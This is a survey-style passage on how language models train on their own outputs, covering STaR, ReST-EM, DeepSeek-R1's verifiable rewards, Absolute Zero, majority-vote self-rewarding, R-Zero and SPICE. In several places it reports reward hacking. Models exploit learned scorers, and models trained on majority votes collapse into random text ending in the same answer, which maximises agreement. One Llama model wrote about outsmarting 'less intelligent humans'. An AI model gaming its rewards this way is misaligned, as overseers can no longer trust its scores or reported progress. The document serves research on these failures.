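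Replacing the verifier with a stronger model is often the easiest option for developers of small models. The smaller model then catches up with an existing one, much as in distillation. A company with the most capable model has no stronger one to use, so its loop can continue only if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Feng and colleagues argue that it usually is, for people as well as machines. If so, a verifier can help a model produce better answers than the verifier could produce itself, until the verifier can no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones. That point may come early for essays or long-range forecasts, where people disagree about quality or have to wait years for the outcome. It comes much later for programs that have to pass unit tests, because the result does not depend on anyone's estimate of the right answer.

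## Self-training on answers that a program can check

An exact check, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests or a proof checker, is close to a perfect verifier, so almost every answer it accepts is correct. But it usually checks only the final answer, and a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

Researchers have trained language models on their own checked output since at least 2022, and the models have improved, often by a lot. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general rule. Researchers still disagree about whether these models learn to do anything new or only become more reliable at what they could already do.

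### Keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

Many datasets contain thousands of questions with answers, but few of them include worked solutions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a language model write the missing solutions itself. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and repeated four steps:

1. The model sees about ten worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each training question.
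2. A program compares the answers with the key and keeps the reasoning that led to correct ones.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there. The program keeps this reasoning too if it ends in the right answer, but removes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything they kept, and the resulting model writes the next round of solutions.

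Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations. GPT-J reached 60.0% when trained to answer without reasoning, and a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger reached 73.0%. The original model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, but after 16 rounds it got 89.5% right on sums of numbers with one to five digits. The gain on school word problems was smaller, from 3.1% to 10.7%, and took dozens of rounds.

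The loop includes hints because a question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to its training data. Without hints, the model stops improving once it stops solving new training questions, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA reached only 68.8%. The loop also needs a model that can solve some problems at the start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving even on addition.

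CommonsenseQA offers five options per question, so a guess is right 20% of the time. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of the questions and guesses on the rest. It answers 44% correctly, and about a third of the reasoning that passes the filter is unsound. When Zelikman and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to get more varied solutions, more of the correct answers came from bad reasoning, and on addition problems the written steps became meaningless. More variety helps a filtered loop only if the filter can separate the better outputs from the worse ones.

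In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a simpler version, called ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They dropped the hints, which in early trials had produced many solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions, keeping at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate.

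Test accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points in both subjects, but the gains soon ran out. In programming, most of the improvement came in the first round, and the second made the model worse. In mathematics, accuracy was 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. Scores on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the models were overfitting to a small set of problems. Repeating the process still helped, since a single round with three times as many solutions reached only 40.3%.

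Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of the model on a human solution to each of about 5,000 problems, and another on a correct solution to each that the model had written. The second copy did better, though people had still supplied the problems and the answers. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it already writes.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

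In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. When a program computes the score from an exact check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The best-known example is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The paper's first model, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and learned without any worked solutions.

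R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each training question. A program rewarded answers that matched the key or, for programming questions, passed a set of tests. (It also rewarded the required format, which the following example leaves out.) The training method then compared each answer's reward, *r*, with those of the other 15:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive *A* makes an answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87, so rare successes have a strong effect. But if all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. A question that the model can solve 1% of the time produces at least one success in only about 15% of groups of 16.

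DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when it gave several answers to each problem and the most common one counted. Early accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) give 71.0% instead of 77.9%, because that was the figure in circulation before DeepSeek revised its paper. Part of the gain came from the model's answers growing steadily longer, and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in the run.

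This loop discards its old data, as the first collapse experiments did. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, DeepSeek trained it on each answer once, and the updated model wrote the next batch. This continued for about 650 rounds, compared with nine in the OPT experiment. The set of questions and the method of checking answers stayed the same throughout.

DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to score reasoning tasks because models in long training runs learn to exploit such scorers' mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. The exact check it used instead stayed useful for 10,400 training steps. The finished R1 model also needed learned scorers for helpfulness and safety, but DeepSeek used the preference-based ones only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since more steps could lead to reward hacking.

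Qualities not covered by the check did not improve in the same way. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, was hard to read, and did less well at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek addressed these problems in R1 by adding thousands of conversational examples and a reward for keeping to one language, though the reward slightly reduced accuracy.

### Longer sums without an answer key

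An answer key limits a loop to problems that someone has already solved. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, tested how far small transformers could get on harder problems without an answer key. A program generated the problems and the models trained on their own answers, so in most experiments nothing outside the models checked the answers.

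The researchers first trained a model with 14 million parameters on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written backwards so that the units come first. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums one digit longer than before. The researchers added these answers to all the earlier data, including the original correct sums, and continued training. The model reached 100 digits after about 84 rounds and was still almost perfect at that length.

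The method works because a model that has learned to add numbers of one length usually gets most sums right when the numbers are one digit longer. If nearly all the new answers are correct and the wrong ones follow no pattern, the rule for addition still best explains the data. When Lee and colleagues inserted errors on purpose, typical mistakes such as dropped digits did more damage than random digits. The model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after 5. Beyond a certain level, though, errors in one round caused more errors in the next until accuracy crashed, which the researchers call an error avalanche. The model also became more likely to repeat its old mistakes as training continued.

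Sums written in the usual order are harder for these models, and accuracy collapsed within ten rounds. Wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers discarded answers much shorter than the longest in their batch. With that filter, a model trained on sums of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits over 60 rounds.

Multiplication needed a stronger filter. Starting from 5-digit numbers, an unfiltered model got only 13.7% of 6-digit multiplications right after seven rounds. The researchers then trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. In one test with 5-digit and 6-digit numbers, this vote raised the share of correct answers in the new training data from 31% to 93.3%. When voting was combined with the length filter, the models multiplied 9-digit numbers almost perfectly by round 31.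 Voting works if the models make different mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them share. In an experiment on finding paths through mazes, voting among three models did about as well as a program that checked each path exactly.

These results go beyond a limit in Ferbach and colleagues' theory, in which selection can only increase the frequency of outputs the first model already produces. A model trained on 16-digit sums would almost never write a correct 100-digit one, but its successors did. Outside information still entered through the correct sums, the steady increase in length and the researchers' knowledge that wrong answers tend to be short. Few real tasks can be made harder in steps as regular as adding one digit. Lee and colleagues also tried a faster schedule, which reached 10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. They chose what to add next based on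 the model's accuracy on test problems, and measuring that accuracy does require an answer key.

### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the problems as well as the solutions, and used Python to check both. Each problem is based on a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

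To create a problem of the first two kinds, the model looks at some of its earlier ones and writes a new program with an input. Python runs the program twice and rejects it if it crashes or gives different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes part of the answer key. The same model then tries to solve the problem several times, and Python checks the results. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for having written the problem is

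1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A problem gets a reward of 0.75 if the model solves it a quarter of the time, and zero if the model always or never solves it. This favours problems that are hard but still possible. The loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

They measured the average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks before and after training:

| Starting model | Before | After |
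|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter coding model's average math score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on problems about programs. Its overall score was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the two larger coding models kept improving.

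The title refers only to this stage of training. These models had all already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. Python also supplied outside information in each round, since it determined what the programs did. The results for the general 7-billion model suggest that much of its gain was easy to obtain. It ended at 46.8, while the version its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 46.7. Learning to write better problems mattered less than learning to solve them. When the researchers trained the model only as a solver, it still reached 45.4.

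Python checks only the answer, not the reasoning before it. The Llama model occasionally wrote disturbing passages while solving problems, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and nothing in the reward discouraged this. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such loops still need human oversight.

### Does the training add ability or only bring it out?

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can already solve it, in a sense. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

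1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a *p* = 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1% with one attempt (pass@1) and about 92% with 256 attempts (pass@256). Training that raised *p* to 90% would raise pass@1 from 1% to 90%, but pass@256 only from about 92% to nearly 100%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models from several families before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better when each model had only a few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During training,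 the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The original model solves one problem 10% of the time and the other 2%. The trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
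| Original model | 6% | 55% | almost 100% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Lucky guesses could exaggerate the original models' results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and for 24 of 25 problems from a set of school problems. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests. The trained models' solutions were already fairly probable under the original models, and six different training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, by contrast, let models solve problems they could not solve before, because they learned new ways of reasoning from a stronger model.

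The rewards also carried little information, which fits this view. R1-Zero received about 5.3 million of them, which would take up less than a megabyte if stored as yes-or-no values. That leaves little room for new mathematical knowledge, so the model probably learned most of what it used during pretraining. But a small amount of outside information doesn't by itself rule out new skills. AlphaZero learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, given little more than the rules.

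By contrast, Singh and colleagues' fine-tuned PaLM 2 model beat the original at every value of *k* they plotted, though its lead was usually largest at *k* = 1. Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflicting results. ReST-EM ran for only a few rounds and limited how many solutions each problem could contribute. Singh and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1.0, whereas Yue and colleagues used 0.6. The lower temperature reduces variety, which may hurt a model whose answers had already become less varied.

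The training runs may also have been too short. One of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero, and they suggest that continued scaling might overcome the limit. But more steps on the same problems may not be enough, since pass@256 fell as training went on. A longer run would have to move on to problems that the model could not learn from at the start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond its initial abilities.

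The order of problems might matter because a model learns almost nothing from a problem it almost never solves. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers will contain a success only 0.16% of the time. Practice on easier problems may raise the success rate enough for learning to begin. This happened in Zelikman and colleagues' addition experiment without hints, where the model did poorly on sums of each length until it had mastered the next shorter length. Lee and colleagues' models made the same kind of progress over a much longer range. These results show that a model can get past its starting point, but addition only requires repeating a short procedure, so they do not show that a model will do the same in competition mathematics.

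Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an ability the model already has. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the long problem about 35% of the time. The original model could do every step, but nobody would have seen it solve the problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so they only consider practical numbers of attempts. Their finding therefore applies to what a model can do within about a thousand attempts, and the experiments on addition show that some loops go further than that.

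Better pass@1 helps users in either case, because few want to read 256 answers, and outside mathematics and programming they often couldn't tell which one was right. The difference matters more for a self-improving loop, because a loop that only raises pass@1 will run out of things to learn once the model reliably solves everything it could occasionally solve at the start. Current methods have not reached that point, since Yue and colleagues found a large gap between the trained models' pass@1 and the original models' pass@256.

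The training can also harm a model in ways that accuracy does not measure. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as a method that prioritizes accuracy and often worsens calibration as a result. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. This effect seems plausible because the model trains only on reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so its training includes no examples where doubt would have been appropriate.

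### How narrowing differs from losing the tails

The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found resembles the loss of tails in the copying loops. In both cases, rare outputs can disappear because a finite sample misses them. A method the model uses in 1% of its attempts is absent from a group of 16 answers about 85% of the time. Training then makes the correct methods that did appear more likely, and the rare one becomes rarer.

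Copying, however, removes good and bad outputs alike, while an exact check is designed to remove wrong answers. A drop in variety is therefore not necessarily harmful. The diversity score *D* from the copying loop, for example, would fall even if the model kept every correct method and lost only its mistakes. The harm comes from losing correct solutions, which pass@k can detect.

In a copying loop, a larger sample preserves errors as well as correct solutions. With unlimited samples and an exact check, an ideal learner would instead keep every correct solution to a problem, in the same relative proportions as before, and drop everything else. Real models use the same parameters for all problems, so training that helps with one can still make another harder, as in the table above.

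The damage is easier to find and repair than in the web-text case, because the developer has the training problems on file and can test whether the new model still solves them. There is no similar list of the obscure facts that a language model has forgotten. The developer can also put correct solutions from earlier models back into the training data, or return to the original model. STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original model in every round, so only the selected solutions carry over. Singh and colleagues found that restarting made little difference on the programming problems they trained on but gave clearly better results on a separate programming test.

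### How far exact checks reach

In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by reliability, from proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with more reliable verifiers. Self-training works in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, and degrades where they can't.

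A proof checker verifies every step, so it catches faulty reasoning that an answer key would miss when the final answer is correct. But someone must first state the theorem in a formal language, and a mistake in that statement can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim.

Outside mathematics and ordinary programming, Chen and colleagues describe systems that check database queries by running them, and others that test plans against a formal set of rules. Most of the systems in that part of the survey use this feedback to revise an answer while the model is in use, but several also use it for training. These checks are exact, but they don't cover everything a user wants to know. Running a query shows that it works, but not that it answers the user's question. A plan can obey every stated rule and still fail because the rules left something out. Chen and colleagues also mention software that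 detects unsupported claims in medical summaries. This software can make mistakes, so it has the same limits as any imperfect verifier.

Skills learned on checkable problems can carry over to other problems, but the evidence is mostly for transfer from one checkable subject to another. Practice on programs made Absolute Zero better at mathematics. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero also did well on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Those questions also have definite answers, and the model was weaker at writing.

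Zhao and colleagues suggest extending their method to simulations, scientific experiments and the physical world. Experiments also provide an outside check, but one may take weeks and be very expensive, whereas Python can check thousands of short programs in minutes. R1-Zero needed millions of checked answers, so a loop that learned as much from each laboratory result would be far slower. Measurement error would also make the check inexact. Chen and colleagues add that even a perfect verifier doesn't determine which problems are worth solving. Absolute Zero's reward favours problems that are difficult for the model, whether or not the answers are useful.

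## Loops in which the model grades its own answers

No program can check the answers to most questions people ask. To train a model on these questions without human help, a developer can have it grade its own answers and then train it on the ones it rates best. Experiments with this method are the closest laboratory test of a closed loop, because the model in training produces both the answers and the grades. The models usually improve at first, but if training continues, most of them get worse while the scores they give their own answers keep rising.

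### Why a model can learn from its own verdicts

A model can gain from judging its own answers only if its verdicts are better than chance. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this advantage the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

In the earlier invented example, a verifier raised the share of valid proofs from 30% to 79%. If the model itself had given those verdicts, its gap would have been 49 percentage points, and a new model that reproduced the kept proofs perfectly would improve by that amount.

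Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap whichever grading method was used, although they got some answers right. Larger models usually had a gap. With some grading methods, the gap relative to the room left for improvement also grew steadily with pretraining compute.

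The gap also depends on the task. The largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed this by less than a percentage point. Checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model was right 9% of the time, and filtering raised this to 26%. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing on sudoku, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

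Song and colleagues repeatedly trained four Qwen1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on solutions to school word problems that each model had generated and accepted. In all four, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Part of the first round's improvement in the two smaller models came from learning the required answer format. Pass@k rose for small *k* and fell for large *k*, possibly because the models had rejected rare correct answers.

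The gains probably end soon because filtering removes only the mistakes the model can recognise. Song and colleagues also found that filtering with a given verifier produced smaller gains when the generator was stronger, since a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. For filtering to keep helping, a model that gets better at answering would also have to get better at judging.

Chen and colleagues describe similar evidence from systems that revise their answers while in use. They cite an influential finding that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying sometimes makes it worse. Almost all the newer systems in their survey base their criticism on external information, such as a program's output or a source they look up.

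### Sharpening

According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a model's output cannot create information that the model lacked. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, but argue that a model may contain knowledge that is hard to extract. For example, the number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, but finding 89 and 97 still takes computation. On this view, self-training makes the model's existing knowledge easier to use.

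Huang and colleagues call the process sharpening. It shifts probability towards the answers the model itself scores highest. In their main analysis, the score is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. This is easy to compute for any one answer, but it is hard to find the answer with the highest score.

Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, which gives that complete answer a probability of 36%. A program that always picks the most probable next token starts with A, so it never finds the most probable answer. If a developer samples 50 complete answers and keeps the most probable one, it will almost certainly be the 36% answer. Fine-tuning can then teach the model to give this answer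 straight away.

Huang and colleagues did this with 50 samples per question. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school word problems. These are relative increases over always picking the most probable next token. Mistral-7B gained 9% on competition mathematics, with a large margin of error. The researchers chose model-task combinations that had looked promising in earlier tests and reported the best point in each training run, so typical gains are probably smaller.

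The method has two limits. First, the answer must appear in the samples, so an answer with a probability of one in a million takes about a million attempts to find. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid needing so many attempts, but only for models with a suitable structure. Second, the most probable answer has to be a good one. Every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so the score can favour short answers that skip necessary reasoning.

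### Training on a majority vote

A common way to let a model grade itself is to sample many answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. Each answer that agrees with this majority gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens if one round of training on these rewards runs to completion. If the majority answer has probability *p* before the round, its probability afterwards is

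pk / (pk + 1 − p)

where *k* is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly training follows the reward. The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *k*, whether or not that answer is right.

The following example is invented. On half of the problems, the right answer makes up 60% of the samples. On the other half, it makes up 30%, one particular wrong answer makes up 45%, and the rest are scattered. With *k* = 2 and enough samples for a reliable vote, training has this effect:

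| Round | Right answer, first half | Right answer, second half | Favoured wrong answer, second half | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 45% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 75% | 21% | 62% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 86% | 13% | 77% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 92% | 7% | 87% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Accuracy stops at 50% because the original vote was right on half of the problems. The developer could have reached 50% without training, by sampling many answers to each problem and using the vote. *SeRL* (2025) proposes a method of this type, partly so that a single answer after training should be as accurate as the vote was before. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most likely answer drives that answer's probability to 1 even when it is wrong.

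He and colleagues checked this on real problems, using a reward for confidence instead of a vote. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems for 100 passes. In 22 cases the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more certain of it. In the other three cases, training corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

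Chen and colleagues list self-confirming loops among the typical failures of systems that rely on weak verifiers. Majority voting can create such a loop because it rewards a model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model makes the same mistake in 95% of its attempts and answers correctly in the other 5%, training will nearly always reward the mistake instead of the correct answer, which makes the mistake still more common. A developer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would conclude that the model had improved.

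### From agreement to collapse

In the invented example, accuracy levels off above its starting point, but real models have often done much worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with majority-vote rewards. In each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each, and the researchers updated it once. They tested it on competition problems outside the training data.

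At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained with the correct answers. Its accuracy peaked at roughly double that of the original model. With two of the three training sets, it essentially matched the best result of training with correct answers. The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy there peaked after 400 to 600 steps, before the model had seen every problem once, and then collapsed. It also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training continued for more than two passes. A model trained on DAPO with the correct answers kept improving gradually.

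When the model collapsed, its agreement with itself rose sharply. Shafayat and colleagues found that its output had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward, which is based on how often the model's answers agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model trained on majority votes that reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its final answer.

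The formula for a single problem can't produce this result, because it can only make an answer popular if that answer was already the favourite on that problem. A real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a slight general preference for "0" can spread. When "0" wins the vote on a few problems, training strengthens it there, and the same change makes "0" more likely on other problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment. Removing the shared direction in which answers to different problems could shift together stopped collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse was worse with more training problems and with models that were less certain at the start. The paper's theory isn't yet useful for forecasting, since its predictions were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

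The number of problems also matters for a simpler reason. With only a few, the model soon gives the same answer to each problem every time. All of its answers then get the same reward, so it has nothing left to learn and training effectively stops. Shafayat et al. saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of a single competition. He et al. trained for 600 steps on sets of DAPO problems of different sizes. Training was stable with 32 and 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more.

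Two changes made Shafayat and colleagues' loop more stable without adding any correct answers. The first was to take all the votes from the original model and never update them. The trained model then can't raise its reward by changing which answers count as correct, and it did about as well as with updated votes. But the original model is then a fixed, biased verifier, so mistakes in its votes stay in the training data. The second was to train only on the third of the problems where the original model's answers agreed most with each other. Accuracy kept improving for three passes and came close to that of ordinary training on the whole set with correct answers. Training on problems the model already mostly solves is safer, but the model also learns the least from them.

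### How long the gains last

He and colleagues made the most systematic study so far of how long such rewards keep helping. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that a model can compute for itself. One was the majority vote, and the others measured the model's confidence in different ways. All five raised accuracy and later lowered it, but they failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, since each extra token lowers that probability.
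- Two rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition, since a model is very certain about the next word of a phrase it keeps repeating.
- The majority vote, and a reward for being far from indifferent between possible next tokens, led to a slower decline.

The researchers then tuned the training settings for each reward. Nearly every setting ended in decline, and the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They conclude that the limit is fundamental and not a matter of engineering. One small model and a handful of rewards are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion, but other models behaved in much the same way. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that long training with a majority vote reward failed in every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Long training with a confidence reward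 failed in all of them, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which collapsed after about 200 steps.

The starting model made a large difference in He and colleagues' experiments. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. A Qwen model of the same size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions did not collapse during the run, and more than 80% of its rewards remained correct. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse to choose which model to train, since measuring it needs no answer key and took less than a fifth of the computation of a full comparison.

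It is less clear what the early gains consist of. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the original model's vote was nearly always wrong, and trained the model on those votes. After 100 steps none of the labels were correct, yet the model improved on two sets of competition problems. The improvement can't have come from the answers. He and colleagues think that training made the model favor its most likely answer more strongly in general, which helps on any problem where that answer is right. They also cite another group's finding that early gains come partly from learning the expected format.

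*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that earlier studies had traced some gains to rewards unrelated to correctness, and others to test problems that had leaked into the pretraining data. According to the paper, it is still unclear when training without labels works. Shafayat and colleagues ran all their experiments on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. A model of that type held up much better than others in the weak-supervision study, so their early results may not carry over to other models.

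### Having the model check the solution

Voting only counts how often each answer appears. He and colleagues also tried a reward based on the model reading each solution and judging whether it is correct. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a combination takes only a little arithmetic, so it is easier than searching for one that works.

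With this reward, two small Qwen3 models did much better than with a confidence reward. About 200 steps into training, the verdicts became less accurate as the model produced wrong solutions that passed its own check. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model solved correctly kept rising. The instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model went from solving just over 60% of the puzzles to more than 80%. The version with only pretraining improved with just one of the two prompts asking for a verdict.

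He and colleagues class this as an external reward because arithmetic has an objective answer. But the model in training still graded the answers, so the check was not external. The result is better evidence that a loop can keep improving on the model's own grades when the model is good at checking answers and poor at searching for them. Countdown is an unusually favourable case, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

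### A model that writes its own questions and votes on the answers

In the experiments above, people or existing datasets supplied the problems. *R-Zero* (2025) has the model generate those also. It uses two copies of one pretrained model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver is about 50% certain of its answer. The researchers then freeze the Challenger, filter its questions by difficulty, and train the Solver on them, using the Solver's own majority votes as the answer key. The cycle then repeats.

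Qwen3-4B-Base gained an average of 6.49 points across mathematics benchmarks after three cycles. VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of the voted labels used as its answer key fell from 79% in the first cycle to 63% in the third, as judged by a much stronger model. One of the researchers acknowledged that this decline was a fundamental problem for such systems.

The decline follows partly from how the Challenger is rewarded. When a program supplies the correct answers, as Python does in Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero, the most instructive questions are those the model gets right half the time. But when the labels come from a vote, they are unreliable on questions that split the Solver's answers. The Challenger is therefore rewarded for writing questions that the loop is bad at marking. If the labels kept losing 8 percentage points of accuracy per cycle, most of them would be wrong by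 the fifth cycle.

The Solver improved even though more than a third of its final labels were wrong. This can happen because scattered errors do less damage than errors that follow a pattern. Some of the gain may also have come from greater decisiveness or better formatting. Three cycles are too few to tell whether the improvement would have lasted.

### Taking the answers from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this kind of self-play stalls. First, factual errors in the questions and answers build up as the model trains on them. Second, the questions become simpler and more repetitive because the same model writes and solves them, so the writer knows nothing that the solver doesn't.

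Their remedy is to let the question writer read something. One model plays both roles. As Challenger, it gets a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. As Reasoner, it has to answer without seeing the passage, and a program compares its answer with the one taken from the text. The Reasoner tries each question eight times, and the Challenger's reward depends on *s*, the share of correct attempts:

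exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The reward is 1 when half the attempts are correct, 0.82 when a quarter are, and 0.04 when all or none are. Here, a split among the attempts does not mean the question's answer is less reliable, because that answer comes from the document and not from the Reasoner.

Liu and colleagues trained four models for 640 rounds and tested them on mathematics and general reasoning:

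| Starting model | Average score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 32.4 |

All four did better than the same models trained with R-Zero or Absolute Zero, although Liu and colleagues ran those comparisons themselves. The gains were smaller without the documents.

The researchers also tested whether the Challenger and the Reasoner had both improved. The Reasoner's success rate on questions from the round-200 Challenger rose from 55% to 85% by the end of training. The round-200 Reasoner's success rate fell from 55% to 35% when it was given questions from later Challengers. This drop could also mean that more of the later questions were faulty, since nobody checked that the Challenger had read the passage correctly, but the benchmark results make this unlikely to be the whole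 explanation.

### Which of these loops are closed

By a strict definition, most of these loops are open at some point.

| Loop | Where the questions come from | What decides whether an answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Existing datasets | The original model's probabilities |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Existing datasets | The current model's votes |
| He and colleagues, Countdown | An existing set of puzzles | The current model's verdicts |
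| *R-Zero* | The model | The current model's votes |
| Liu and colleagues | The model, using documents | Answers taken from the documents |
| Zhao and colleagues | The model | Python |

R-Zero comes closest to a closed loop, since copies of one model produce the questions, the labels and the grades. But it started with a model pretrained on human text, and people designed the rewards and the filter. SPICE gets new outside information from every document, although no person writes the questions or grades the answers.

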